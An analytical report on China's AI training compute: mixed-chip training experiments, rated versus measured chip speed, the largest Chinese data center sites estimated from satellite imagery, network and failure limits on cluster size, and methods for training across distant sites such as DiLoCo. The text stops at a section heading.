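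The successful experiments mostly join different makes of chip at the boundary between pipeline stages. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did so in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* because data and tensor parallelism need all the chips in a group to combine results, whereas a pipeline stage only passes its output to the next. They linked eight Nvidia H200s and eight AMD MI325Xs and trained two small language models, giving the Nvidia chips slightly more layers. The mixed system reached 98 percent of an all-Nvidia server's speed on one model and 94 percent on the other. These figures must be per chip, since the mixed system had twice as many chips as the server.

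It was also an easy test, because the AMD server on its own was only 1 to 2 percent slower than the mixture. Even with such similar chips, training often hung during development, and the engineers had to debug it extensively to make it stable.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of Nvidia A800 servers and servers with another vendor's chips. Two servers of each type together ran 1.56 times as fast as the Nvidia pair alone and 1.64 times as fast as the other pair alone, which is about 80 percent of the two pairs' separate speeds added together. Doubling the system to eight servers raised its speed by at most 51 percent, to at most about 60 percent of the four pairs' separate speeds added together. Mixing doesn't account for all of that loss, because a uniform cluster would also lose some efficiency on so small a model.

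The largest synchronous tests come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips, 256 of each of four types. They compared the result with the sum of what the four groups achieved separately:

- When the mixed cluster processed four times as much data per step as a single group, it reached 104 percent of the sum.
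- When it processed only as much data per step as a single group, it reached 77 percent.

The result above 100 percent is possible because some of the chips worked badly alone. Chips that were fast but short of memory had to recalculate results or move data to the CPU. In the mixed cluster, chips with more memory handled the early layers, which need more memory, so the other chips were free to calculate. Chips with ample memory would gain less from mixing. The 77 percent figure may be too pessimistic, since a uniform cluster of 1,024 chips would also lose efficiency if each chip had a quarter of the usual data.

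Splitting the work unevenly was faster in the tests. On 1,408 chips of two types, each step took 26 percent longer with an even division of the layers than with the tuned division. Tang and colleagues also trained on 2,432 chips of two types. The best result across all their tests was 16 percent better than separate training. *HetAuto* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Hong Kong and the delivery company Meituan, describes a system that plans the division of the work automatically. In tests on up to 736 mixed devices, its training throughput was as much as 1.57 times that of rival methods.

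These experiments measured speed over short periods, and the largest is small next to the clusters that leading developers use. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Di-PS*, trained a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to 10,112 accelerators of different types in nine clusters, but the clusters did not work synchronously. Judging by the clusters' total ratings, the chips ranged from about 220 to 512 trillion operations per second. Each cluster contained one type of chip and trained its own copy of the model, and a central system merged the copies every couple of hours. These exchanges took about 6 percent of the time. A slow cluster therefore doesn't delay the others, but the method changes how the model learns.

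### Paper speed and delivered speed

A developer who divides a job by the chips' ratings will often divide it badly, because the ratings predict training speed poorly. Qi and colleagues measured how many tokens per second each chip processed when 16 chips of one type trained a 24-layer model:

| Chip | Rated 16-bit speed, relative to an A100 | Measured training speed, relative to an A100 |
|---|---|---|
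| Nvidia A100 | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia H20 | 47% | 65% |
| Huawei Ascend A2 (910B generation) | about 90–130% | 67% |

Huawei's chip trained about as fast as the H20, although Huawei's chip is rated at least 1.9 times as high. The test used one Huawei server but two servers for each type of Nvidia chip, which should have helped Huawei. With only 16 chips, the test can't show how either make performs in a large cluster.

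Other companies' chips can also fall short of their rated speed. Li and colleagues described a non-Nvidia chip in Alibaba's fleet that is rated 37 percent faster than the H20 and has twice its memory. When Alibaba first ran generative models on it, the chip reached only 80 percent of the H20's speed because the standard software distributed the work poorly across it. Alibaba's engineers then matched the H20's speed by rewriting parts of the software. Better software can therefore close some of the gap between rated and delivered speed.

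The best-known conversion rate between Huawei and Nvidia chips comes from a leaked transcript. In July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, answered investors' questions in private. According to the transcript, which spread online, Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked Liang's ratio of four chips to one Blackwell against the specifications. If the chips were 910Cs, 16,000 of them would equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells on paper, or about three to one. The H100e ratings in ChinaTalk's count give a similar figure, about 4,900. If they were from the newer 950 series, which Liang mentioned, 16,000 would equal about 3,100 to 3,600 Blackwells, or 4.5 to 5.1 to one. Liang's ratio falls between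 those for the two chips.

That ratio also suits inference, where memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed and Huawei is more competitive. It is much too generous for training. Cunningham estimates that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, trains as fast as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs. At that rate, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would do the training work of only 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells. The estimate comes from a model of the hardware, and nobody has published a side-by-side test at scale.

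Number formats probably explain much of the difference for the 910C. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format that can represent both very large and very small numbers. The 910C doesn't support FP8 in hardware. It can run a finished model in INT8, which uses whole numbers, but training would normally fall back on 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed. The 910C's rating of about 0.77 H100e assumes the full 8-bit speed. At that speed, a little over three 910Cs match one Blackwell on paper. At half the speed, it takes about 6.5. The ratio would reach eight or ten to one if the 910C's training efficiency were 65 to 80 percent of the Blackwell's, which is plausible.

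Counting each H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed already removes the advantage of 8-bit training, so the H100e total shouldn't be cut again for it when estimating run size. The remaining adjustment is for Huawei chips' lower training efficiency. Cunningham puts it at 30 percent, which Huawei reported for a tuned run on roughly 6,000 Ascends.

### What Chinese developers use for pre-training

Leading Chinese developers still seem to pre-train their large models mostly on Nvidia chips. For Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) read advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up inference with CUDA, and another advertisement gave priority to people with experience of Ascend and Cambricon chips. Z.ai wrote that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic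 chips.

The study's best guess is that these companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth as many as Z.ai's largest models. The evidence is indirect, since job advertisements show which skills a company wants but give little indication of how many chips it has. Still, the conclusion agrees with Cunningham's finding that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. The main exception is Meituan, which reported pre-training a very large model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators.

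Companies that own many types of chip seldom combine them in one job. Li and colleagues examined six months of jobs on 155,410 GPUs in Alibaba's shared fleet, which contains a dozen types. More than 99 percent of the jobs specified a single type. The data exclude the pre-training of Alibaba's largest models; companies usually do such training on dedicated clusters of their most advanced hardware. Most of the jobs were also small enough to fit on one type, so the figure reflects convenience more than technical limits. The largest runs would gain the most from mixing, but there is little public evidence about them. Cunningham found that Chinese platforms for mixed hardware mostly assign separate jobs to separate types of chip.

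### What the other chips can do

Chips that can't join the pre-training run can still contribute to the model. Much of the surrounding work consists of running copies of a model that don't depend on one another, so each copy can use whatever chips are available:

- Synthetic data: a finished model writes examples for a later model to learn from.
- Reinforcement-learning rollouts: the model attempts a task many times, and a second program scores the attempts.
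- Evaluation: the developer runs each new version of the model through tests.

In modern reinforcement learning, generating attempts takes most of the time. Updating the parameters needs a synchronized cluster, as fine-tuning does, but slower chips elsewhere can generate the attempts. Cunningham concluded that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve its current users and handle much of its post-training. That would leave its Nvidia chips free for pre-training.

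Alibaba already divides its work in a similar way. Batch jobs such as model evaluation and data generation make up about 22 percent of the workload in its shared fleet, and nearly all of them run at low priority on whatever capacity is free. A single user's request can also use two types of chip. Reading the prompt depends mostly on arithmetic speed and writing the answer mostly on memory speed, so a chip with fast arithmetic can read the prompt and a chip like the H20 can write the answer. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, two chips from different vendors had a third less throughput than two A800s when serving a model.

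Moving other work off the best chips could free up much of their capacity for the final pre-training run, which Cunningham estimates may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model. A mixed national stock can therefore support a bigger run than subtracting the unsuitable chips would suggest, provided that the best chips are in one place and their owner reassigns them this way.

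### The largest uniform pool

A synchronous run that uses one type of chip could draw on at most the largest pool of a single type. At the end of 2025 that was the Ascend 910C, with about 650,000 chips, or 0.5 million H100e, which was 27 percent of the in-country stock. The pool has grown during 2026 to a little over 0.9 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e, but its share of the 2.5 million H100e now in the country is almost unchanged at 28 percent. A run could use the whole pool only if every chip were available and on one network.

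China has more H20s, about 1.5 million, but they supply only 0.22 million H100e. Matching 100,000 H100s on paper would take about 670,000 H20s, nearly half of China's stock, and that many chips would have far more results to exchange. The 910Bs are not all alike. The experiments in *ETH* (2026), a paper on mixed-chip training, combined three versions, the 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4, which differ in speed, memory and communication.

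The smuggled Nvidia chips are also a mixture, but they are easier to use together. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips includes about 140,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 350,000 H100e, and the other 310,000 H100e are mostly Hoppers. Adding the legally imported H800s would bring the Hopper pool to about 430,000 H100e. The H100, H200 and H800 all run on CUDA and have nearly the same arithmetic speed, and Nvidia's library can connect different generations of its GPUs. A job that used all three would still have to fit the H100's smaller memory and run over the H800's slower links. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) presents a system that places GPUs of different generations in the same data-parallel group, so mixing one vendor's chips is a smaller obstacle than mixing vendors.

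The smuggled chips may provide more total training speed than the 910Cs. If a smuggled Blackwell trains as fast as a GB300, 140,000 of them would do the work of 1.1 to 1.4 million 910Cs, which is more than China has. But the smuggled chips would be harder to gather and maintain, because smugglers sell through many dealers and, as ChinaTalk notes, Nvidia would not service such clusters. It is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

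## How large a cluster can one site offer?

The largest Chinese site researchers have measured holds about 123,000 H100e, or 5 percent of the in-country stock. Its chips are in four buildings, and outsiders can't tell whether the owner has connected them into one cluster. Buildings at China's two largest measured sites hold roughly 20,000 to 40,000 H100e each, so a run confined to one building could use at most about 1.6 percent of the stock.

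### The largest measured sites

The best public estimates of individual sites come from Epoch AI, which studies satellite images of data centers. The table lists five Chinese sites and, for comparison, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data center in the world. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing equipment needs, excluding cooling.

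| Site | H100e | IT power (MW) | Kilowatts per H100e | Likely chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 1.8 | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 | Ascend 910C, some 910B |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 | 3.7 | H20, Ascend 910B, 910C and 950PR |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 | 2.5 | Unknown |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 | 5.3 | H20 |
| Colossus 2 (United States) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 0.8 | Nvidia |

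The largest of the Chinese sites is a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, run by the Chinese data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips but marks this as speculative. VNET has described the campus as oriented toward large language models, including training. If all its chips were Ascend 910Cs, at 0.77 H100e each, the site would hold about 160,000 of them.

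Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, had one working building with 19,000 H100e in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Satellite images from August 2026 showed three, with 81,000 H100e in total. A fourth should bring the total to 104,000 around the end of December, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028.

Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has nearly twice as many chips as Horinger but 40 percent of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates its computing power at 32,000 H100e, all from Nvidia H20 chips. Globaia's copy of the underlying data (2026) lists 213,211 chips.

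None of these sites comes close to Colossus 2, which has 59 percent as much computing power as all the AI chips in mainland China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 lowers that to 5.5 percent. The largest American site held 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, so China's largest measured site is now about as big as the largest American site was two years ago.

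Colossus 2 has 12 times the computing power of the VNET campus but less than six times the IT power, because Chinese operators use chips that do less work per watt. They need more buildings, cooling and network equipment for the same computing power.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation:

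1. Researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity.
2. They subtract the heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the IT power.
3. They infer the type of chip from what the owner is likely to have had when the building opened.
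4. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network, and multiply the number of chips by the speed of one.

At Zhangbei, 169 MW works out to about 790 watts for each H20, and each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e.

The images also show when a building starts operating. In a December image of Zhangbei, snow lay in the fan openings of some cooling units, which suggested that those units were off, since warm air from a running unit would have melted it. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the colored smears that spinning fans leave on a satellite image, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside.

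Cooling equipment shows how many chips a building could hold, but some of the racks may be empty. Horinger's local development zone reports that about 76 percent of its racks are in use, so Epoch AI multiplies the campus's chip capacity by that rate. It lists no similar correction among its inputs for the VNET campus. If the same rate applies there, the VNET campus holds about 94,000 H100e instead of 123,000.

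About 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where another figure was available for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it.

The type of chip is a larger source of error in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although the power estimate changed by only 2 MW. Epoch AI had decided that H20s, 910Bs and 950PRs filled much of the space it had assigned to 910Cs. The estimate for Zhangbei fell even further, to a quarter of the 130,000 H100e in a table that Epoch AI published with its June 2026 study of record sites.

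The VNET figure could have the same error, because 160,000 chips would be a quarter of the 910Cs ChinaTalk counted in China at the end of 2025. The same 221 MW would support only about 42,000 H100e with H20s, but well over 123,000 with smuggled Blackwells.

### Sites that no one has measured

The five Chinese sites in the table add up to 337,000 H100e, about 13 percent of the working figure of 2.5 million. Epoch AI estimated in early December that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it tracks are American. American permits are often public and give the number and size of a site's generators, while researchers have to study Chinese sites mostly through overhead images.

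Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so it probably hasn't missed many bigger ones, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a summary of its research on record sites. That argument is weaker for China, where Epoch AI started searching later and had fewer documents.

Electricity statistics suggest that much data center capacity has not been measured. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) cites the Ulanqab statistics bureau, which reported that data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW. Even at full power, the VNET campus would use only about 310 MW with its cooling, and the Envision campus had not yet opened, so other data centers drew at least 600 MW. Some of that went to ordinary cloud computing, and Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, so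 the power was more likely spread across many unmeasured sites than used by a single very large one.

China may still have one very large site. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, a Tom's Hardware article, summarizes a Bloomberg report in which an anonymous source said that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had finished a 1-gigawatt data center and switched on part of it. If the gigawatt includes cooling, the building has room for about 470,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than half of all those in China, so it is almost certainly far from full. Chinese companies can build a data center of that size much faster than Chinese factories can make the chips to fill it.

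Another candidate is in the far west. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, Chinese companies planned 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and about 70 percent of that capacity was to be grouped together. That would be about 80,500 H100s and H200s, as large on paper as Horinger is now and much better for training. But the figures come from planning approvals, which don't show that the chips arrived.

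### Why a site is not a cluster

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The buildings may have separate networks. Epoch AI also cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that operators can divide a site among many users and jobs.

Two of Horinger's three zones have enough cooling for AI chips. The three working buildings hold about 19,000, 22,000 and 40,000 H100e. The largest building has room for only about 52,000 Ascend 910Cs.

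An owner can join buildings on one campus into one cluster. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, so a round trip between buildings 2 kilometers apart adds about 20 microseconds to a training step that usually lasts seconds. The owner needs enough fiber and switches to carry the traffic. If a new network costs 10 to 20 percent of the computing system, as Pilz and colleagues estimated, Horinger's would cost roughly $0.4 to $0.9 billion, a serious expense but small compared with the cost of the chips.

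It is harder to join chips that serve different customers. Two Chinese technology companies have already taken all 120 MW of the Envision campus's first phase, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026). If they split it evenly, each has about 24,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye think Horinger also serves a range of users, although Huawei equipped it with servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

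A site can also be divided among several types of chip. Wuhu has about 173,000 chips of four types, which together supply 53,000 H100e. Its 23,000 Ascend 910Cs supply the most, about 18,000 H100e, so a run on a single type of chip could use only about a third of the campus's computing power.

Bloomberg's source said that Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, had built or was operating several clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs would equal about 7,700 H100e.

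### Network layers

Inside a cluster, the chips connect through layers of switches. A switch has a fixed number of ports. In a common design, each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for chips and the other half for the layer above, so that every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. If a switch has k ports and each chip needs one, the largest possible network is:

- two layers: k² ÷ 2 chips
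- three layers: k³ ÷ 4 chips

With 64-port switches, two layers connect 2,048 chips and three layers connect 65,536. With 128-port switches, the limits are 8,192 and 524,288.

A single job on all of Horinger's roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs would therefore be too big for three layers of 64-port switches. Huawei could use larger switches, add a fourth layer or let some chips share links. Each extra layer adds delay and parts that can fail, and shared links slow the job whenever many chips send data at once. The formula shows why a network that works well for 10,000 chips can't simply be extended to 100,000, but it doesn't set a hard ceiling.

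### Supernodes

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by joining more of them with a very fast internal network, in a system it calls a supernode. One version has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks, and connects every chip directly to every other, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*.

One such supernode provides about 295 H100e of computing power. Nvidia's comparable product, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, provides about 182. Huawei offers more computing power per fast-connected group, at least on paper, but needs five times as many chips.

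Supernode size matters because a developer can keep the heaviest traffic, which runs between chips that share a layer of the model, inside one supernode. The lighter traffic between copies of the model can then use the slower network that connects the supernodes.

The drawback of this design is its complexity. Each 384-chip supernode uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. A 50,000-chip job would depend on 900,000 of these modules. If each one ran for an average of 10 million hours before failing, one would fail about every 11 hours.

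Huawei's next supernode will have 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) describes a plan to join 64 supernodes into one cluster with 524 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, which is about 265,000 H100e, or about 4,100 per supernode. The full cluster would need about 524,000 chips, but Epoch AI expected Huawei to make only 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026. The supernodes are also too large for many existing buildings. Epoch AI assumes that the next building at Horinger will hold about 76,000 of the 950DT chips, or nine supernodes.

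### How often a large job stops

In synchronous training, one chip failure normally stops the whole job. If chips fail independently, the average time between interruptions is one chip's average time to failure divided by the number of chips.

If each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or a little under six years, a server with eight chips would run for almost nine months between failures, while a job on 50,000 chips would stop about every hour.

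The assumed rate is realistic. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, including software and network faults, during 54 days of pre-training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is one per 50,700 chip-hours. Less is publicly known about Huawei's chips. If they failed twice as often, a job on 25,000 of them would stop about once an hour.

After each interruption the engineers have to replace the faulty machine, restart the job from the last saved copy and redo the work done since then. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save also takes time. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

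time between saves = √(2 × time to save × average time between interruptions)

If a job stops every 60 minutes and needs one minute to save its progress, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 60), or about 11 minutes. The next table shows the total time the job would lose, assuming one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. Saving takes one minute and restarting takes 10 in the slow case, compared with five seconds and two minutes in the fast case.

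| Chips in the job | Average time between interruptions | Time lost, slow recovery | Time lost, fast recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 11% | 3% |
| 50,000 | 1 hour | 30% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 45% | 13% |

If a job recovers slowly from failures, doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 chips would increase its useful output by only about 57 percent. With fast recovery, the increase would be about 90 percent. Very large runs are possible despite failures, but a developer that can't recover quickly gains much less from a bigger cluster.

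ByteDance appears to have learned to recover quickly from failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, a 2025 paper, describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97 percent of its time on productive training. The company's system keeps standby machines ready and stores copies of the job's progress in nearby servers, which is faster than using a distant storage system. The table also gives a 3 percent loss for fast recovery at about that size. The same methods would lose around 8 percent at 50,000 chips, if they worked as quickly on a cluster five times as large.

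### Training efficiency on large Chinese systems

Time lost to failures comes on top of the speed lost while the job is running. Published training efficiencies for large Chinese systems range from about 30 to 55 percent:

- ByteDance reached 55 percent on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs with a dense model of 175 billion parameters, according to its 2024 paper on a system called MegaScale.
- Huawei reported about 50 percent on 8,192 Ascend chips for Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters.
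- Huawei reported 30 percent on roughly 6,000 Ascends for Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters.

The last model is a mixture of experts, which has many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. This reduces the arithmetic, but the chips spend more of their time communicating because they have to send each piece of text to the right networks. Most leading Chinese language models now use this design, so 30 percent is a better guide to a large run on Ascends than 50 percent.

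All three results come from companies describing their own tuned systems, and none of the clusters had more than 13,000 chips. Meituan's run on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators suggests that much larger jobs are possible. At 30 percent efficiency and with 8 percent of the time lost to failures, a 50,000-chip job would average about 28 percent of its peak speed.

### Could the chips move to one larger site?

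Operators can move servers between sites by truck, so current sites don't determine how large a future cluster can be. The destination needs enough power and cooling, and installing the servers takes time. Epoch AI allows about three months for an operator to fill a finished building with AI servers.

The quickest option is to fill empty racks. If Horinger really has 24 percent of its racks free, Huawei could raise the campus from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e without a new building, assuming the power supply and cooling can support full occupancy.

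Running all of China's roughly 900,000 Ascend 910Cs at one site would take about 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, assuming each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, as at Horinger. With cooling, the site would need nearly 2 gigawatts. Even Colossus 2 has only 1.25 gigawatts of IT power.

Building a site takes between one and two years. Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took an average of about two years from the start of the shell to operation near full capacity, and it estimated 550 days for a similar building at Wuhu. VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation, but the next four are on course for about two years. Chinese builders are not obviously slower than American ones, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

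VNET's campus could become China's first site with several hundred thousand H100e. Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100e and 700 MW there by September 2027. Reaching that with 910Cs alone would take about 500,000 chips, more than half of China's present supply. Epoch AI bases this projection on the size of the buildings, so a shortage of chips could leave many racks empty.

If the power and cooling at Z.ai's data center are finished, it could house about 360,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs, or 15 percent of the in-country stock, and filling it would take months instead of years. Z.ai doesn't have that many chips, so most would have to come from other companies' data centers. Those companies would be unable to use their chips during the move, and engineers would have to reconnect the thousands of optical links in every supernode.

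A developer can link the sites that already house the hardware instead of moving it. Whether this works depends on how much data the training run must send between sites.

### DeepSeek's planned site

DeepSeek wants 160,000 or more Ascend 950DT chips for a new data center in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The site, in Ulanqab, has a planned capacity of about 1 gigawatt and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

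Each 950DT counts as about half an H100e, so the 160,000 chips in the order add up to roughly 80,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has today. They would fill about 20 of Huawei's 8,192-chip supernodes. At the power per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building, they would need just under 300 MW, which leaves most of the planned gigawatt for later orders.

DeepSeek intends to use these chips to answer users and has no current plan to train on them. The hardware would allow training, since Huawei markets 950DT clusters for training as well as inference. The chips would all be the same type, at one site and under one owner, which is unusual in China. But delivery depends on how many Huawei can make, and 160,000 is half of the 950DT output that Epoch AI expected for 2026.

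## Can distant sites be joined into one run?

Several groups have trained a single model across sites hundreds of kilometers apart. The distance itself slows training only a little. The slowdown depends mainly on how much data the sites must exchange, how often, and how fast the link is. Two or three of China's largest campuses could probably share a run without losing much speed, but the published Chinese tests are too small to prove it. The best-known claim, 98 percent efficiency over 2,000 kilometers, closely matches the result of a test on 24 chips.

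### What crosses the link

The traffic on the link between sites depends on how the developer divides the run. Tensor parallelism needs an exchange after every layer. Even a few milliseconds of delay each time would add up quickly, so developers keep it inside one site. A pipeline sends only one layer's results across the link in each direction, while data parallelism sends changes to all the parameters at every step.

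When a model with one trillion parameters is trained with data parallelism, each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at each step, assuming two bytes per parameter. A link that carries 1 terabit per second needs 16 seconds to send that much. If the chips spend 10 seconds computing each step and then wait for the data, the step takes 26 seconds and the run loses 62 percent of its speed.

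If the sites exchange data only every hundred steps, they compute for 1,000 seconds and then wait for 16, which wastes less than 2 percent of the time. The table shows the share of time the chips spend computing at other link speeds.

| Link speed | Time to send 2 TB | Exchange every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 6% | 86% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 38% | 98% |
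| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 86% | 99.8% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 98% | 99.98% |

Distance barely affects these figures. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometers of fiber, a thousandth of a 10-second training step. A long link can still run far below its rated speed, because the sender learns late about congestion and lost data. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes a test over 1,000 kilometers between Nanjing and Beijing. Gateways that managed congestion separately at each end raised throughput from 25 to 96 gigabits per second.

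### Keeping nearby campuses in step

Ordinary synchronous training across two sites needs a very fast link. In the example, keeping the exchange to one second of each 10-second step would take 16 terabits per second. A shared national network offers one user far less than that, but dedicated fiber can provide it. A pair of fibers carrying 80 wavelengths of light at 400 gigabits per second each has a capacity of 32 terabits per second.

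Four of the five Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured lie within about 300 kilometers of one another, in Inner Mongolia and neighboring Hebei. The two largest, in Horinger and Ulanqab, are only about 130 kilometers apart in a straight line. This geography suits the method better than China's reputation for scattered chips suggests. The four sites together hold about 284,000 H100e, 11 percent of the in-country stock, though they have different owners and different chips.

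Google has trained a leading model across several data centers. According to its 2023 technical report on Gemini, it trained the largest version synchronously, with the sites connected by its own network. The company didn't publish the distances between sites or the number of chips, so the loss of efficiency is unknown.

Chinese network researchers expect leading developers to take the same route. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on training across data centers from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, predicts that developers of the largest models would use at most three sites, all in the same city and with the same type of chip. They would connect the sites directly by fiber and run their usual training software. If they could, they would move the servers into one building instead.

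### Letting each site train alone

Google researchers developed DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, to reduce the traffic. Each site starts from the same parameters, trains on its own data for a set number of steps and then reports how far its parameters have moved. A merge takes the average:

average change = mean over all sites of (parameters after local training − parameters at the start)

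Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after local training it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The average change is −0.08, so plain averaging would set it to 0.92. DiLoCo uses the −0.08 as a direction for the update and adds momentum from earlier merges, so the new value might be 0.91. In the original 2024 experiments, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and merges them at different steps, which avoids sending the whole model at once. The sites also keep computing while the data travels. But they still have to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest.

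*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes that dependence. A central program running on ordinary processors merges the model fragments that have arrived and leaves out offline sites. It waits briefly for late arrivals and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. In the experiments, eight groups of chips each sent one of 24 fragments at every step, so the whole model was merged every 24 steps.

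In the trillion-parameter example, each site would send about 83 gigabytes per step under that schedule. With 10-second steps, this takes 67 gigabits per second in each direction, about 1/24 of what full synchronization would need with the same overlap between computing and sending. Chinese researchers have demonstrated links of 100 gigabits per second over long distances.

The loss of quality in Google's experiments was small. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were also comparable for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters at a time.

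When groups ran at different speeds and the central program merged their results without waiting for late ones, a small model's average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period brought it back to 37.0.

Google also simulated what happens when extra chips at other locations become available partway through a run. With twice as many chips for half the total computation, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75 percent of the original time, which is what perfect scaling would give. Ordinary synchronous training took 2 percent longer than with no extra chips, because the slow exchanges took more time than the extra chips saved.

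Separate groups also limit the damage from hardware failures. In a simulation of 150,000 chips that each failed once a year, eight groups did useful work 98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a synchronous system that could drop faulty machines. But the tests on real hardware used only about a thousand chips, and leading models have around a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

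China's Di-PS project ran a much larger test, merging copies of a model from nine clusters every couple of hours. If the clusters' ratings refer to 16-bit arithmetic, its roughly 10,000 accelerators amounted to between 2,200 and 5,200 H100e. The test makes the method credible for ten thousand weak chips, but the whole system equaled at most about 0.2 percent of China's present stock.

Model quality is the main uncertainty at larger scale. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that earlier work had matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of a model, but had focused mostly on how well the models predicted text and much less on how they performed after fine-tuning. Google's 2026 experiments found no harm to later post-training, though again only on small models.

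### The claim of 98 percent over 2,000 kilometers

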